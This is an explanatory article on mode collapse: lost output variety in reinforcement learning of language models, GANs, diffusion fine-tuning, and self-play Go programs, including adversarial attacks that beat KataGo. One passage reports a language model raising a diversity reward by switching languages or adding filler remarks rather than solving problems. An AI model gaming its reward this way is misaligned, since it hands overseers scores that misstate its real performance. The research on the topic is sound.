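# Mode collapse in reinforcement learning and generative training, and the risk it poses to self-improving AI systems

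## What mode collapse is and why it might stop a system from improving itself

Mode collapse is the loss of variety in a trained machine-learning system's output. A collapsed image generator draws the same few faces, although its training pictures showed thousands. A collapsed game-playing program settles on one opening when several would win. Researchers first used the term for image generators and later applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts and training makes the high-reward ones more likely.

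Developers of language models now often run such training as a cycle. A model writes answers, software scores them, and the next version of the model trains on the best ones. A loss of variety does more harm in this cycle than in a finished product, because one version's narrow output becomes the next version's training data. A system that stops producing different answers may have nothing left to learn from, and it may keep repeating an error that all its answers share.

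### Policies, modes and entropy

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. A policy is the set of probabilities a language model or game-playing agent uses to choose its next token or move. A mode is a distinct kind of output or strategy to which the system gives substantial probability, such as proof by induction or proof by contradiction. Mode collapse occurs when a system concentrates its output on one or a few modes when more were available and useful.

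Entropy is a number for how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely.

A model might use four methods on one type of geometry problem, each in 25% of its attempts. Each method contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits, so the entropy is 2 bits. After training, the model uses one method 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The favoured method now contributes about 0.04 bits and the other three about 0.07 each, so the entropy falls to roughly 0.24 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of modes, which falls from 4 before training to about 1.2 after.

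All four methods in this example still have some probability, which is normal because a language model generally gives every possible text a probability above zero. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) therefore defines collapse in reasoning models as a decline in the effective number of valid solution strategies, without requiring any strategy to vanish. A method that appears once in a hundred thousand attempts is effectively lost.

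### Rewards, evaluators and loops

A reward is the number that training uses to make an output more or less likely in future. It is a verifiable reward if it comes from an automatic check, such as comparison with a known answer or a test suite. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines an evaluator as anything that turns a candidate output into a signal of quality, such as a proof checker, a test, a learned reward model, a language model acting as a judge, or a human rater. Under the survey's definition, a system improves itself when it takes part in producing a better version of itself or of its outputs, where "better" always means better according to some evaluator.

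In a self-improvement loop, a system's output helps to make its next version better. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires two properties of such a loop. The first is autonomy, which means that the loop runs without continuing human annotation or correction, though it may use separate teacher models and verifiers. The second is continuity, which means that each round builds on the outputs of earlier rounds. In the paper's scheme, the model gathers or generates data, selects from it, trains on the selection and refines its answers at the time of use, while automatic evaluation runs throughout. Continuity makes mode collapse especially dangerous because variety lost in one round carries over to later rounds.

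### Mode collapse, model collapse and loss of quality

Mode collapse differs from the similarly named "model collapse", which is the progressive loss of rare content, then of quality, when each generation of a model trains on the output of earlier ones. Mode collapse can happen to a single system in a single training run. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes model collapse as a process in which a model gets better on common cases while it deteriorates on rare and difficult ones, and each round starts with slightly less rare material than the last.

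Researchers do not consistently distinguish "mode collapse" from "model collapse". In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 publications and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some define it as any rise in average error, others as a spread that shrinks to zero or the disappearance of rare data, and one of the eight definitions is itself called "mode collapse". *Context Collapse* (2026) still lists conflicting definitions from that set.

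Any of these problems can occur without the others. A single round of training on verifiable rewards may collapse a model onto one correct method while raising its accuracy. Model collapse may remove rare content while all the main modes survive and average quality holds steady. Poor quality can also occur alongside great variety. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled programs from three versions of the Llama 3.1 model. The base model, which had no instruction training, produced the most varied programs by a standard similarity measure, but very few of them ran.

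Even when two of these problems appear together, one need not cause the other. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a case in which someone fits a bell curve to data, draws new data from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to that data, and keeps repeating this. The spread shrinks towards zero while the expected error grows without limit, but the error grows because the centre of the curve drifts away from the true centre, not because the spread shrinks.

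### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual way to see what a model can still reach is pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k sampled attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard method of estimating it. For each problem they draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k (they used 200), count the c correct ones, and compute

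1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k attempts picked from the n are all wrong. Averaging the result over problems gives pass@k. If the true success probability p of an attempt is known, the formula for one problem is simply 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 5%. Reinforcement learning then produces a model that always solves A and never solves B.

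| Attempts (k) | Base model, A | Base model, B | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 7.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 40.1% | 52.6% | 50% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 96.2% | about 98% | 50% |

The trained model does much better on a single attempt. But if answers can be checked, the untrained model does slightly better with ten attempts, and with 64 the trained model solves only about half as much as the untrained one. The trained model will never solve B, however many times it is sampled. This matters for a self-improvement loop because a later round can reward a solution to B only if the model produces one. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) and other papers have found similar reversals in real reasoning models.

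Variety helps at large k because only one of the k attempts has to be correct. Chen and colleagues showed this by varying temperature, a setting that, when raised, flattens a model's probabilities before sampling and makes its samples more varied. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with a hundred.

Still, pass@k measures variety only indirectly. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Diversity* that it also depends on how often each attempt succeeds. A model with only one method scores 100% at every k if that method works on every problem.

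### Why measures of variety disagree

Researchers measure variety in the next token, the wording, the meaning or final answer, and the method. It can rise at one of these levels while falling at another.

Training logs usually report token entropy. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the formula, which is the one above applied to the model's choice of next token at each position. Wu and colleagues compared its average with the entropy of the final answers, using 32 responses per question from models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards:

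| Trained model | Token entropy | Final-answer entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 54.5% → 65.4% |
| DAPO-32B | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 43.0% → 61.3% |

Each step of the text had become harder to predict, even though the final answers varied less. This can happen because many different routes can lead to the same answer. Accuracy rose in both models, so much of the lost variety was presumably among wrong answers. But in three other trained models, both kinds of entropy fell.

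Outputs can also become more varied in wording while becoming less varied in meaning, or the reverse. Shypula and colleagues gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks, sampled 32 programs for each, and treated two programs as the same in meaning if they produced identical outputs on every test input. Preference tuning, which trains a model towards answers that people or other models prefer, made the programs more alike in wording and structure but increased the number of distinct working behaviours. Duplicates became more common among working programs, but so many more programs worked that the total still rose. In creative writing, the wording became more varied after preference tuning, while a language model acting as judge found the stories closer in concept and theme, at least before the researchers weighted its scores by quality. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs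 by Merging Models* (2026) reports a similar result for instruction-tuned models, which were more varied than their base models in words and less varied in meaning. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found that the correlation between entropy over meanings and measures based mostly on wording varied between data sets.

Varied wording becomes a less reliable sign of varied meaning when a developer rewards it directly. In an experiment in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), the reward included a count of distinct four-word sequences. On mathematics problems, the model often raised its count by switching to another language or adding remarks on how hard the problem was, and its single-attempt accuracy was lower than with no diversity reward.

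Distinct methods are the hardest thing to count and probably the most relevant to self-improvement. Yu and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model with six reinforcement learning algorithms and grouped the correct solutions by core strategy. Every trained model they could report on had narrowed somewhat, keeping between 83.7% and 99.9% of its effective number of modes. Token entropy was a poor predictor of which had narrowed most. Among the smaller models, the one trained with Clip-Cov finished with one of the lowest token entropies but kept 96.0% of its modes, while the one trained with KL-Cov kept more entropy but only 94.8% of its modes. The gap is small and each algorithm was run only once, so the order of those two could be chance, but this result would not be expected if token entropy were a reliable measure of narrowing.

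Part of the explanation is that total entropy adds together different things. Yu and colleagues split the entropy over complete responses exactly:

H(response) = H(right or wrong) + p₊ H(response, given right) + p₋ H(response, given wrong)

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer. If two of the earlier model's four equally likely methods lead to the right answer and two to a wrong one, the entropy is 2 bits, counting each method as one response. Training that removes both wrong methods and leaves the right ones at 50% each lowers the entropy to 1 bit. Training that removes one right and one wrong method and leaves the other two at 50% each also lowers it to 1 bit, but the model has then lost a correct method. Raising total entropy again does not solve this problem. There are vastly more wrong lines of reasoning than right ones, so, as Fu and colleagues argue, the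 added spread tends to go into errors. They propose an "effective entropy" to which only correct responses contribute.

A more basic defect of scoring each output on its own is that the scores do not fall when variety does. Replacing a hundred different good essays with a hundred copies of the best one raises the average mark. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a study of AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of outputs fell 6.5-fold. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, gives this as a reason collapse persists in commercial products. The typical output looks better than before, and the loss shows only across a large collection. A loop that relies on such scores can therefore appear to improve steadily while its outputs become less varied.

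### The argument that collapse stops self-improvement

The risk to self-improving systems can be set out in four steps.

1. The loop learns from its own output. The current version produces the attempts, an evaluator scores them, and the next version trains on the result.
2. Each round narrows that output. Training moves probability towards whatever scored well, and useful alternatives that scored slightly worse, or that happened not to turn up in the sample, become rarer.
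3. Later rounds need variety to find improvements. Training can reinforce a better method only after the model has produced it at least once, and a batch of near-identical attempts gives the evaluator almost nothing to choose between.
4. So progress stalls, or a flaw is fixed in place. If the surviving mode contains an error that the evaluator misses, no remaining attempt avoids the error and so exposes it. Every copy of the model then shares it.

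Some direct evidence shows that a flaw can become entrenched. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compared 256 responses per question before and after training with verifiable rewards. It found that answers became more concentrated even on questions the base model almost never solved, and that on hard questions they often concentrated on a wrong answer. An evaluator that shares the model's weaknesses makes this worse. Chen, Wang and Qu describe loops in which the reward depends on the model's own confidence, so training reinforces the mistakes the model is most certain about.

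It is less clear how well this argument applies to real systems. Developers can add human data, new problems or outside checks, so that the loop no longer learns only from its own output. Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that fully closed loops do degrade, but that no practical system has to run one. They also conclude that nobody has yet established how little outside information is enough. The narrowing in each round may also not be harmful, since getting better at a task means dropping worse options.

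## Image generators that reproduce only part of their training data

Researchers first studied mode collapse closely in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. The discriminator is an evaluator that trains alongside the system it scores. GANs were the leading method of producing realistic images for several years, but diffusion models and the closely related flow models have since replaced them in most image generators.

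### The two-player objective

Let D(x) be the discriminator's estimate that image x is real, and G(z) the image that the generator makes from random input z. The objective is

min over G, max over D:  V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where the first average runs over training images and the second over generated ones. V is high when the discriminator gives real images a probability near 1 and generated images a probability near 0. Updates to the discriminator raise V, and updates to the generator lower it.

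Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the best discriminator for any given generator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data and p_g are the probabilities of x in the training data and in the generator's output. Against this discriminator, V falls to its minimum of −log 4, or about −1.39, only when the generator matches the data exactly. Mode collapse cannot be the outcome of this ideal game. But the proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and that training adjusts the generator's probabilities directly instead of adjusting network weights. Real training alternates small updates to the two networks. Goodfellow and colleagues already warned that a generator trained too long without discriminator updates could turn many different random inputs into the same image, which they called "the Helvetica scenario".

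### Why the output moves from mode to mode

Suppose the training data fall equally into eight clusters and the generator puts one eighth of its output in each. The discriminator correctly gives images in seven of the clusters a 0.5 probability of being real, but it gives images in the eighth a probability of 0.6, which is slightly too high.

1. Only the second term of V depends on the generator. It is the average of log(1 − D) over generated images, which is −0.69 in the first seven clusters and −0.92 in the eighth. An even spread averages −0.72. Putting everything in the eighth cluster gives −0.92, and no generator confined to these clusters can do better, because an average cannot be lower than its lowest term.
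2. The discriminator then trains on the new output. The eighth cluster now holds one eighth of the real images and all the generated ones, so the best discriminator gives it a probability of 1/8 ÷ (1/8 + 1), or about 0.11. It gives the other seven a probability of 1.
3. The generator now scores better in any other cluster, so its output moves to one of them. The discriminator adjusts again, and the cycle repeats.

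*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) describes each ordinary generator update as a partial collapse towards a single point. The generator and discriminator can cycle as each responds to the other, and whether they settle depends on how fast they change. The same cycling occurs in rock-paper-scissors when both players keep adjusting to each other's latest strategy, and it can occur in game-playing programs that train against themselves.

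Collapse benefits the generator only because each generator update treats the discriminator as fixed. Against the discriminator's best response, the collapsed generator in this example gets a V of −0.39, while the evenly spread one gets −1.39, which is much better because the generator minimises V. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the formula requires this comparison because the maximisation over the discriminator is inside the minimisation over the generator, but alternating updates do not enforce that order.

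Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, identified a further cause. The discriminator scores each image separately, so its feedback gives the generator no reason to make images that differ from one another. Once the images have become identical, they all receive the same correction, so training changes them all in the same way and they stay identical.

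### Counting modes in a ring and in stacked digits

Metz and colleagues tested this on artificial data made of eight clusters of points arranged in a ring, which makes it easy to see which clusters the generator covers. The standard GAN moved around the ring and never gave substantial probability to more than one cluster at a time. They then tried "unrolling", which calculates how the discriminator would change over its next several updates and trains the generator against that future discriminator. With ten steps of unrolling, the generator soon spread its output over all eight clusters and continued to cover them.

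A harder test uses images made of three random handwritten digits, one in each colour channel, which gives 1,000 equally common combinations. Metz and colleagues drew 25,600 samples from each trained generator, identified the digits with a separate classifier, and counted the combinations that appeared at least once. They used two sizes of discriminator:

| Unrolling steps | Modes found, discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | Modes found, discriminator half the generator's size |
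|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 628 |
| 1 | 65 | 524 |
| 5 | 236 | 732 |
| 10 | 327 | 817 |

This count is lenient because a combination counts as found if it appears once in 25,600 samples, when it should appear about 26 times. The result also depends heavily on the size of the networks. Metz and colleagues chose small ones because GANs of a more usual size found all 1,000 modes without unrolling. Separate runs of the same network can also differ. In *Kolmogorov-Smirnov GAN* (2024), a plain GAN found about 985 modes in four runs and only 98 in a fifth.

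Ordinary photographs have no labelled combinations to count, and looking at samples is a poor substitute. Metz and colleagues trained GANs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and saw no obvious difference in quality between those with and without unrolling. They then tested how well each generator could reproduce the training images, by searching for the random input that brought its output closest to a given image. Of the four settings they compared, ten steps of unrolling gave the closest match for 61% of the images, and the standard GAN, with no unrolling, did so for under 1%.

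### Estimating the number of distinct images from duplicates

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated how many different images a GAN can produce from how soon it repeats itself. The method relies on the birthday paradox: among only 23 people, two probably share a birthday. If a generator produces N images equally often, the probability of at least one duplicate in a batch of s images is about

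1 − exp(−s² / 2N)

The probability of a duplicate reaches 50% when N is about 0.72 s², which Arora and Zhang round to s². They drew a batch, used software to pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked by eye whether any pair showed essentially the same picture. If the software missed duplicates, the generator would seem more varied than it was, so they treat their results as upper bounds on its variety.

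DCGAN, a standard GAN design, was trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Batches of about 400 generated faces contained a duplicate at least half the time, which implies fewer than 160,000 distinct faces. Batches of 640 contained one 90% of the time. The formula gives about 115,000 distinct faces from the first result and 89,000 from the second, so the two roughly agree. A different design called ALI needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates at least half the time, which implies about a million distinct faces. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, batches of 50 generated cars were enough, which implies about 2,500 distinct cars, fewer than the 6,000 photographs of cars in the data set.

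The nearest training photographs looked clearly different from the duplicated images, so the GANs had not simply memorised their training data. But the test can make uneven output look like a small range. A generator that makes one image 10% of the time and millions of others rarely will probably repeat that image within 20 samples. Arora and Zhang regard such uneven output as a failure in its own right.

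They also found that the number of distinct images grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off. This is similar to an earlier theoretical prediction that a discriminator of limited size can score a generator as nearly perfect even if the generator produces a fairly small set of images. The much higher mode counts that Metz and colleagues obtained with the larger discriminator are also consistent with this. These results suggest that when a system learns from an evaluator, the evaluator will not preserve variety if it is too weak to detect when variety is missing.

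### What the remedies changed

Salimans and colleagues let the discriminator compare images within a batch. For each image, their method adds up its similarity to the others and passes the total to the discriminator, which can then recognise a batch of near-copies as fake. People could tell the method's handwritten digits from real ones only 52.4% of the time, barely better than guessing, but this test measures quality, not variety. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) cites stacked-digit results in which a simpler version of the idea, used in a later GAN, raised the number of modes only from 857 to 881.

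*Wasserstein GAN* (2017) changed the training objective from the Jensen–Shannon divergence to the Wasserstein distance. With an optimal discriminator, the original objective measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of real and generated images. This divergence stays at its maximum whenever the two distributions do not overlap, however close they are, so it gives the generator no direction in which to improve. The Wasserstein distance is the least total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other, and it shrinks steadily as they approach each other. A network called a critic estimates this distance by learning to score real images as high as possible and generated ones as low as possible, with a limit on how steeply the score can change.

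This lets developers train the critic almost to completion before each generator update without losing useful feedback. *Wasserstein GAN* attributes collapse to training the generator against an outdated opponent, which this avoids. The paper reports no mode collapse in any of its experiments, though it relied on looking at samples and did not count modes. It limits steepness by keeping every weight within a fixed range, a method it calls "clearly terrible". A later version, WGAN-GP, penalises steep scores instead. In the tests reported in *Kolmogorov-Smirnov GAN*, it reproduced all 1,000 stacked-digit modes in every run.

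Unrolling addresses the same problem by training the generator against the discriminator's anticipated response, but the computation per training step grows in proportion to the number of steps unrolled. Huang and colleagues avoided this extra computation by having the discriminator score each generated image relative to a real one. A generator can beat an ordinary discriminator by moving all its images just past a single boundary between real and fake. Pairing creates a boundary near every real image, so this no longer works. With the same small network and the same penalties on the steepness of the discriminator's scores, a generator trained with the classic objective produced 693 of the 1,000 stacked-digit modes, while one trained with the paired objective produced all of them. Without the steepness penalty on generated images, training failed under both objectives.

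### Diffusion models account for every training image

A diffusion or flow model learns to turn noise into images gradually, and it needs no opponent. *CANDOR* (2026) gives the training rule for a common type of flow model. Training takes a real image x₀ and random noise x₁, mixes them as xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁, and asks the network v to predict the difference between noise and image. It minimises the average of

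‖v(xₜ, t, c) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

where t sets the amount of noise and c is the text prompt. Every training image takes its turn as the target. If the model has lost a cluster, its errors are large whenever training draws an image from that cluster, and the next updates reduce them. A GAN's generator has no such target and learns of a missing cluster only through the discriminator.

Mode collapse is much less likely in diffusion models, but it can still happen. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025) describes a diffusion model that lost variety because its architecture did not suit the data. The next model, trained on the first model's images, lost even more.

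### Fine-tuning with rewards narrows the output again

Developers often fine-tune these models with reinforcement learning so that their images match prompts better or please people more. In Flow-GRPO, a widely used method, the model makes a group of images for each prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. This stage doesn't use training images as targets, so the protection described above no longer applies.

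*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) both measured the effect with the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct images. Both used PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer, as the reward. Scores from the two papers are not comparable.

| Model | Source | Before fine-tuning | After | After, with a KL penalty |
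|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Liu and colleagues | 79.0 | 36.9 | 43.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Liu and colleagues | 72.7 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| FLUX.dev | Tan and colleagues | 5.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

The KL penalty, which discourages the model from departing from the original, recovered only part of the loss. Liu and colleagues' own method, which adds a reward for differences within each group, reached 44.9 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. This was hardly more than the penalty achieved, although the images scored much higher on PickScore.

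Tan and colleagues also explain why entropy, whose fall is the usual warning sign, does not drop. In a flow model, each step of generation adds random noise of a size fixed in advance, and the network controls only where that noise is centred. The entropy of a step therefore cannot change during training, but the network can still learn to turn many starting points into the same picture. With a standard entropy bonus, FLUX.dev still scored 2.7. Rewarding spread in the features that a vision network extracts from the images raised the score to 6.7, above the original model's, but more than half of the gain in PickScore was lost.

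Narrower output does not always mean that a model can do less. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after fine-tuning with Flow-GRPO, on prompts not used in training. Variety among images for the same prompt fell by a third. On four of six skills, including counting and colours, the original model already solved nearly every prompt within 32 attempts, and fine-tuning mainly made success more frequent. But on 11 of the 100 prompts about position, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", the original model failed all 128 attempts, while the fine-tuned model succeeded in 92% of attempts.

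This result qualifies the argument that training can reinforce only what a model has already produced. Zhang and Liu's explanation is that the prompts share a fault, the original model's tendency to ignore words for position, so successes on some prompts corrected weights that all of them use. They did not measure this directly, but it is consistent with their smaller training runs, where new successes came first with objects that the model had practised placing. Position prompts also lost the most variety, and the new skill came with one stereotyped layout. In a version trained without the KL penalty, every image had the same pale background, and different random starting points gave almost identical compositions.

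## Go programs that beat champions and lose to a simple trick

Self-play is training in which a system supplies its own opponents or, in some language-model training, its own problems. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned the game this way and plays far better than any human. But researchers trained another program that beats KataGo in more than 97% of games, yet loses to ordinary amateurs.

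In self-play, as in a GAN, the learner gets its feedback from an opponent that is also in training, so the feedback covers only what that opponent happens to do. A strategy can therefore be very strong against copies of itself and still have a weakness that those copies never attack.

### Exploitability in rock-paper-scissors

Exploitability is how much an opponent who knows a strategy can gain against it, compared with perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, let a win count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Perfect play by both sides averages 0, so a strategy's exploitability is simply the average score of the best reply to it. Against a player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the three possible replies score

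paper: r − s  scissors: p − r  rock: s − p

and the exploitability is the largest of these. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, because paper wins every game. A player who chooses rock half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time has an exploitability of 0.25. Only an equal mixture of all three brings it to 0.

Playing a strategy against a copy of itself does not reveal any of this, because every strategy averages a score of 0 against itself. Rock against rock, for example, is always a draw.

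Suppose instead that each new version trains against the latest one. If the first version always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version beats the one before it in every game, so the training log shows steady improvement, but every version has an exploitability of 1.

Fictitious play ends this cycle by keeping all the old versions and training each new one against an equal mixture of them:

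| Versions so far | Best reply to the mixture | Exploitability of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rock | paper | 1 |
| 1 rock, 1 paper | paper | 1/2 |
| 1 rock, 2 paper | paper or scissors | 1/3 |
| 1 rock, 2 paper, 1 scissors | scissors | 1/4 |
| 1 rock, 2 paper, 2 scissors | scissors | 1/5 |
| 1 rock, 2 paper, 3 scissors | scissors or rock | 1/6 |

The shares gradually approach one third each. Any single version is still completely exploitable, and only the mixture becomes safe.

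Not every game produces such cycles. *GARIP* (2026) tested self-play in six games and measured robustness by training a new opponent against the finished player. In five of the games, plain self-play did not settle, and pulling the player towards a running average of its earlier versions helped. In the sixth, a version of Japanese chess on a 3×4 board, plain self-play did settle and was the hardest method to exploit, with the new opponent winning only 25% of games.

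### Training a program to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually 19×19, and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can calculate a program's exploitability exactly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated a lower limit for it by training a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo.

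KataGo's neural network has a policy output, which gives probabilities for the next move, and a value output, which estimates the chance of winning. A tree search uses both to look ahead before each move. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches. Even with no search, KataGo is competitive with top professionals, and with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best human players.

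The adversary trained much as KataGo did, with a few changes. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required "gray-box" access, meaning the researchers could run the network on any position but did not use its internal weights. The adversary started with random weights and faced an early version of KataGo, then later ones, then versions with more search.

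The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the corrected program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training, and the new adversary found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's value output typically puts its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

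| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows show KataGo with the passing correction, and the last two show it without. More search helps KataGo, but it still lost most of the games at ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

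The adversary is weak enough at Go that human amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo, which beats human professionals. The results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The weakness extends beyond KataGo. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Such a weak player would normally win almost no games against them. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, then studied the adversary's games and learned to use the trick without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

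In 2026, Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that a player can beat the best Go programs by pretending to be hopeless, even when the program starts with a nine-stone advantage. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported his remarks, including his claim that he would have beaten AlphaGo if he had known this.

Beating KataGo with good play is far harder. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in a three-game match (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). But he started with a two-stone advantage, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours per game before shorter time limits applied (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). In the second game he chose an opening that filled much of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up.

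### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness, training new adversaries against each defended program.

The first defence was already part of KataGo. Since December 2022, its developer had started a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent, from hand-written positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but training the adversary further made it effective again with slightly different rings. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. A rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops it from recapturing, which brings a dead group of the adversary's stones back to life. The developer added examples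 of the newer attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, but another ring attack beat the network released that May.

The second defence trained a defender and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved defender. The final defender beat all eight earlier adversaries but lost to the ninth. It also lost to a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate defenders.

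The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of determining whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, using only games the program had played against itself.

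| Defence | Successful attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
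| Vision transformer | Ring, after further training | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separate adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender used 4,096 search visits per move. Against the December 2023 network, the ring attack's win rate fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits per move, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. But the gift attack needed only 6% as much computation as its victim's training, and the separate adversary needed less than 5%.

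Learning to resist any one fixed attack took relatively little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually be enough. But the defenders learned little from one ring about the next, even though the variations are subtle to a human and all about equally easy to defend against.

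### Whether this is mode collapse

Mode collapse would mean that KataGo had concentrated on a few ways of playing and lost others that were useful. The experiments do not show this, because they measured win rates and judgements of positions, not how many strategies KataGo uses. A lack of variety in its moves alone would also not explain why it rates a doomed group as safe.

An error in the network's evaluation explains the games more directly. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, so that a ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The network's internal activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few channels at layer 26. Training on the hand-written positions changed the same channels, which suggests that they are involved in the error but does not show how.

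Training probably left the error in place because the network's experience was too narrow. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence research, KataGo's developer wrote that rings are rare in self-play, so the network has too little data to learn them well. Rings vary in size, in the stones inside them and in the groups around them, and what the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over to them well enough. This fits the failure of the first two defences, which taught the network about particular rings and left many others untested.

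The gift attack needs a somewhat different explanation. According to the developer, similar shapes occur fairly often in ordinary games, but the rule against repetition almost never matters in them. The network's predictions for these positions do not change when the rule changes. His best guess is that the network has learned to treat the shape as harmless and applies this lesson too widely.

Self-play's contribution to this weakness is less certain. Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks were not the cause, since the vision transformer had the same weakness. They suspect self-play, because playing an opponent with the same strength and reasoning provides little incentive to explore, but they do not rule out a more general problem with deep learning.

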